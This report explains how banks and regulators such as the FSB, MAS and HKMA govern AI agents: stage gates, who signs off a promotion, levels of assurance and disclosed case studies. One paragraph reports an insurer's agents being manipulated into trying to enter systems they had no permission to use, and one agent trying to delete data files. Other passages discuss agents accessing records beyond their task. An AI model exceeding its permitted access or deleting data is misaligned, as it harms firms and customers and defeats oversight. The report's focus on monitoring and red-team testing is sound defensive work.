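The FSB wants firms to assess whether an agent's steps were appropriate as well as whether it reached its goal. If the alert agent correctly escalates the bakery's alert but first opens the files of 30 unrelated customers, it would still pass a test based only on its answers. The FSB recommends monitoring which tools and records an agent uses, partly to catch this kind of unnecessary access.

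It also separates an AI system's materiality, meaning its importance to the firm, from its risk. An agent that files meeting notes has low materiality, but it is high-risk if its login also gives access to customer accounts. A firm that decides how thoroughly to test an agent only by the importance of its task would miss that risk.

The FSB's vocabulary does not match the three stages exactly. The table shows the nearest equivalents.

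| FSB term | Meaning | Nearest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger model | A new model that a firm tests against the one in use | Shadow, if nobody acts on the new model's output |
| Human-in-the-loop | A person approves every decision | Advise, or one-click approval |
| Human-on-the-loop | A person steps in periodically or when necessary | Act |
| Human-in-command | People set the extent of autonomy and the limits | Act, for highly autonomous agents |

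"Shadow AI", another term in the draft, has nothing to do with the shadow stage. It means AI tools that employees use without permission.

The FSB calls human oversight of an agent meaningful only if people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It recommends investigating reviewers who approve everything without changes, as well as patterns of overrides that suggest an agent is pursuing the wrong goal. It also recommends that staff who did not design a system monitor it after deployment. For agents that handle money, it suggests controls including a second authorisation above a set value and no direct access to payment systems.

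The final report is firmer on agents than the June draft. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters story, it calls for clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses. The alert agent's forced-escalation rules are triggers of this kind. A firm that designed its controls from the June draft should compare them with the final October text, because the FSB revised its advice on agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers.

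The FSB also dropped a recommendation that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". According to the Express Tribune, it explained that agents do not reason as people do and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This weakens the World Economic Forum playbook's comparison between bringing in an agent and hiring someone. A manager who has watched an employee handle cash carefully for a year can reasonably expect some care with customer records too. That inference is less safe with an agent, which is another reason to promote it one action class at a time.

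The final report also includes a case study of a large life insurer. According to DIGIT, the insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. Shadow running on ordinary cases might have missed this, because these seldom contain a deliberate attack. A gate therefore needs a separate test in which skilled staff try to make the agent misbehave.

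### Singapore and Hong Kong

Singapore's authorities have worked with industry on more detailed tools. The Monetary Authority of Singapore set up Project MindForge in 2023 with banks, industry associations and technology companies. According to the FSB, the group published a paper on the risks and opportunities of generative AI in November 2023 and a toolkit for managing AI risk in March 2026. SAFR, the design for a checkpoint between an agent's decisions and their execution, followed in July 2026.

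Hsu and colleagues consider SAFR more prescriptive than their own Agent Reliability Profile. A Profile records the controls a firm has chosen and tests whether they work, while SAFR sets out how controls should operate when an agent tries to act. A bank could use SAFR to design the alert agent's checkpoint and then a Profile to document it. Neither specifies how low the agent's miss rate should be.

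The Hong Kong Monetary Authority has supervised trials more directly since 2024 through its GenAI Sandbox, which gives banks supervisory guidance, technical support and computing power. The FSB reports that the scheme now also covers securities, insurance and other sectors. A bank can learn early what worries its supervisor, but it still needs a record from its own live queue.

### A capital rule that required a track record

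Bank regulators have asked for a track record before granting authority in at least one other field. Under the international capital standards, a bank may ask its supervisor for permission to use its own credit ratings to calculate how much capital it must hold against its loans. Basel II, the 2004 version of those standards, required the bank to show that it had already used a broadly compliant rating system for at least three years. The rules now in force may differ from the 2004 version and between countries.

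The bank could not meet this condition with a system whose ratings its staff never saw. The ratings also had to play an essential part in approving loans and managing risk, and the Committee would not accept a system built only to calculate capital. It wanted to see that banks relied on the ratings when their own money was at stake. The three years were therefore closer to the advise stage than to shadow running.

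The requirement fits AI agents poorly in two ways. First, the required period is too long. A rating system may stay much the same for several years, but a provider may withdraw a language model well before then. If supervisors applied a three-year rule to each new version of the alert agent, no version would qualify.

Second, a fixed period does not guarantee enough evidence. Suppose a bank has 500 borrowers, each with a 0.2% chance of defaulting in a year. Over three years it would expect three defaults and have about a 5% chance of seeing none. It could meet the time requirement and still know little about how well its ratings predict default. The Basel rule supports granting authority only after a record of real use, but an agent's gate also needs a minimum number of relevant cases.

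### Who signs a promotion

Many banks divide responsibility for risk among three "lines of defence". The first is the business unit that does the work, the second is an independent risk function, and the third is independent assurance, usually internal audit. The FSB suggests building on this structure for AI and keeping the people who test and audit a system separate from those who develop it. The table shows how these roles could work when promoting the alert agent to the act stage.

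| Role | Work before the promotion | What the person signs |
|---|---|---|
| Business owner | Assembles the record and proposes the operating limits | Accepts responsibility for the agent's work, including its errors |
| Independent risk function | Recalculates the scores, checks a sample of the adjudications and looks for missing cases | Confirms that the evidence meets the gate, or refuses |
| Internal audit | Takes no part in the decision | Nothing at promotion; later reports on whether the bank followed its own procedure |

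Internal audit should not approve the promotion, because it would later have to judge its own decision. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies give audit a similar role for models. Auditors evaluate whether the bank's practices are rigorous and whether staff follow its policies, but they generally do not repeat the validation.

In the example gate for the alert agent, a senior compliance officer gives final approval. That officer may not be independent enough, because in many banks the alert team is part of compliance. If the officer's budget depends on the hours the agent saves, someone from another department, such as the team that validates the bank's models, should also sign.

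The agencies use "effective challenge" to mean critical review by people with enough expertise, independence and standing to bring about changes. For example, a junior analyst may notice that nobody sampled the alerts that both the agent and the staff closed, but if she has no power to delay the launch, her review is not an effective challenge. The agencies also say that the quality of validation depends on its rigour and not on how the bank is organised, so a small bank without a separate model team could use a qualified outsider.

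The signed document should identify the deployment, the action classes, the operating limits, the evidence and the date the authority expires. It should also record any objections, so that if the agent later fails, an auditor can see whether the reviewers missed the problem or someone identified it and the approver accepted the risk.

### Three levels of assurance

People outside the bank usually cannot inspect the record the approvers saw. Hsu and colleagues point out that customers, business partners and even examiners currently depend on a firm's own description of its agents. Their Profile therefore states how strong the evidence is and who produced it.

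| Level | Who runs the tests | What the firm may claim | Example for the alert agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Asserted | Nobody | "This is what we believe we have deployed" | Policy and login settings both bar the agent from filing reports |
| 2. Validated | The firm | No critical control failed under the conditions tested | Staff prompt the agent to file a report, and the case system refuses |
| 3. Verified | A qualified independent assessor | The same, tested by an outsider | An assurance firm runs the test and signs its own report |

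At Level 1, the firm compares its documents with the agent's actual settings, and a named owner signs the result. If the policy allows only reading but the login also allows writing, the Profile has to show the conflict. Hsu and colleagues want this level to be cheap enough for a firm to cover every agent it has, with the higher levels kept for agents that could do more harm.

All three levels concern the agent in the firm's own environment. Hsu and colleagues treat comparison between firms separately. An agent earns a "benchmarked" label only after an independent assessor runs it through a hidden, changing set of scenarios in a shared test environment. The result lets a reader compare two banks' agents but provides no additional assurance about how either behaves in production.

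The level of assurance is also separate from the agent's stage. A bank could have outsiders test an agent that is still in shadow, or let an agent act alone based only on the bank's own unsupported description. Level 3 does not mean that the agent makes good decisions. An assessor could confirm that the alert agent never exceeds 100 closures a day without learning whether those closures were right. A reader still has to check the miss rate, the number of cases used to calculate it and how the bank determined the right answers.

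The Profile was a working draft in September 2026, so most public descriptions of agents do not use these levels. Few descriptions contain enough detail for even an asserted Profile, because they rarely list what an agent is forbidden to do.

### What firms have disclosed

The FSB's draft includes case studies from real firms, which it does not name. The table lists the most relevant ones and two examples that Hsu and colleagues cite, from the bank DBS and the payments company Stripe. The stages are inferred from the descriptions. The figures are the firms' own, and there is no sign that outsiders tested them.

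| Firm and task | Stage | Published evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large international bank: proposes fraud-detection rules | Advise; analysts approve every rule | Fraud losses fell by more than 20% | Proposals rejected; genuine payments blocked |
| Regional bank: drafts credit proposals for small businesses | Advise | Over 80% accuracy in extracting financial data; drafting time cut from more than a day to 15 minutes | Number of test cases; errors that approvers accepted |
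| Global bank: prepares research and proposals for corporate clients | Advise, in a pilot | Preparation time halved; about three times as much client dialogue | Wrong or unsuitable proposals |
| International insurer: drafts preliminary underwriting assessments | Advise | Turnaround cut from one to three days to about 45 seconds | Error rate; time that underwriters spend on review |
| DBS: drafts corporate credit assessments | Advise | About 1,500 employees served | Error and override rates |
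| Stripe: writes code changes | Approval before each change takes effect | More than 1,300 changes accepted a week | Changes rejected or later reversed |
| Large international bank: machine-learning model for trading | Stopped in development | No consistent advantage over the existing model | Size of the tests; thresholds |

None of these systems takes consequential actions without a person's approval. The wealth manager Arca also leaves trades to human advisers. Public accounts of agents in finance are therefore mostly evidence about the advise stage. The FSB likewise found little evidence of generative AI trading fully autonomously, though it says firms are exploring agents that scan news, generate signals and prepare orders. It also says banks remain cautious about using AI for core financial decisions in customer-facing business.

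The fraud agent described earlier is the most developed case. The bank's engineers built it in three months on systems that monitor more than 80 million signals a day. But a rule can reduce fraud simply by blocking more payments, and the published account does not give the number of genuine customers the agent's rules stopped. Comparing these rules over the same months with rules that analysts wrote alone would provide much better evidence.

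The regional bank's accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing what it counts. If it means that 80% of individual figures were right, and a credit proposal uses ten of them with independent errors, only about 11% of proposals would have all ten right, and approvers would have to correct the rest. If it means that 80% of whole documents were free of errors, they would have to correct only about one in five. The bank also reports that the system matched manual review at spotting inconsistencies and possible fraud in all test cases, but it doesn't say how many cases there were.

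The insurer's 45 seconds appears to be the time the system takes to produce a draft, which the underwriting team then reviews. The insurer receives about 4,000 requests a month. If each review takes five minutes, underwriters still spend about 333 hours a month on reviews. If each takes ten seconds, the insurer saves much more time, but the review may be a formality.

Another of the FSB's cases includes impressive figures that don't establish any benefit. A large regional bank used machine learning, not an agent, to warn it about small businesses that might stop repaying their loans. In 2022, the system identified more than 95% of the loans that went bad, at least three months before the borrowers had trouble with repayments. The bank contacted borrowers at risk, and over 80% of them avoided default.

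Suppose the system flagged 1,000 borrowers, of whom 200 defaulted, and missed ten others who defaulted. It would have identified 95% of defaults (200 of 210), and 80% of the flagged borrowers (800 of 1,000) would have avoided default. The bank would see the same figures if all 800 had been healthy businesses that never needed help. To show that its calls prevented defaults, the bank would need to know what happened to similar borrowers it did not contact. It could learn this by randomly delaying some calls, if it considered that fair to the borrowers.

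The trading case has the least flattering result and is probably the most useful example of a gate. The bank expected a machine-learning model to beat its existing one. Tests showed that the new model did not do so consistently and that its training data did not represent the data it would process in use. The new model was also more complex and harder to assess. The bank postponed deployment and kept the old model. Few firms publish decisions like this, so readers see many successful deployments without knowing how many others failed their tests.

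### Why claims of adoption are hard to compare

Sceptics argue that the terms in bank announcements have no fixed meaning. BNY has 20,000 employees building agents on its platform and, according to Hsu and colleagues, more than 125 live AI use cases. Neither number shows how many agents can change a customer's record or move money. A bank with thousands of agents that summarise documents may have handed over less authority than one with a single agent that releases payments.

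One reason for the confusion, according to Hsu and colleagues, is that no published standard specifies how a firm should state what an agent may do, how independently it works and what contains it. They also cite evidence that even the teams that deploy agents do not always measure everything those agents can reach. If a firm's staff don't know what its agents can reach, its public statements about them cannot be reliable.

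The FSB found large differences in how banks keep track of their AI. Some large international banks use dedicated software that records each system's purpose, risk rating and approvals, as well as the tools each agent can use. Others, with less AI, rely on spreadsheets. Some of the more mature banks "certify" agents for use within set boundaries. This certification is the bank's own review and approval, not an outside endorsement. Firms that set targets for AI adoption also told the FSB that they struggle to find suitable measures, particularly of the value they gain.

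Firms have legitimate reasons to publish little. If a bank disclosed which alerts its agent closes, launderers could adjust their deposits to match. Supervisors can also inspect records that the public never sees. Outsiders therefore cannot judge from a lack of published evidence whether a bank tested its agent well.

A bank could disclose much more without helping criminals. For each important agent, it could publish:

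- the action classes the agent may and may not carry out;
- whether a person approves each action, and how often reviewers reject one;
- how many cases independent reviewers adjudicated, and how many serious errors they found;
- the dates of the trial, and whether the model has changed since;
- who checked the results, and whether they work for the bank.

A reader could use the third item to work out that the alert agent's miss rate in its shadow run could be as high as about 17%. Launderers could not use that figure to avoid detection, and a reader would learn far more from it than from an announcement that the agent agreed with staff 96% of the time.
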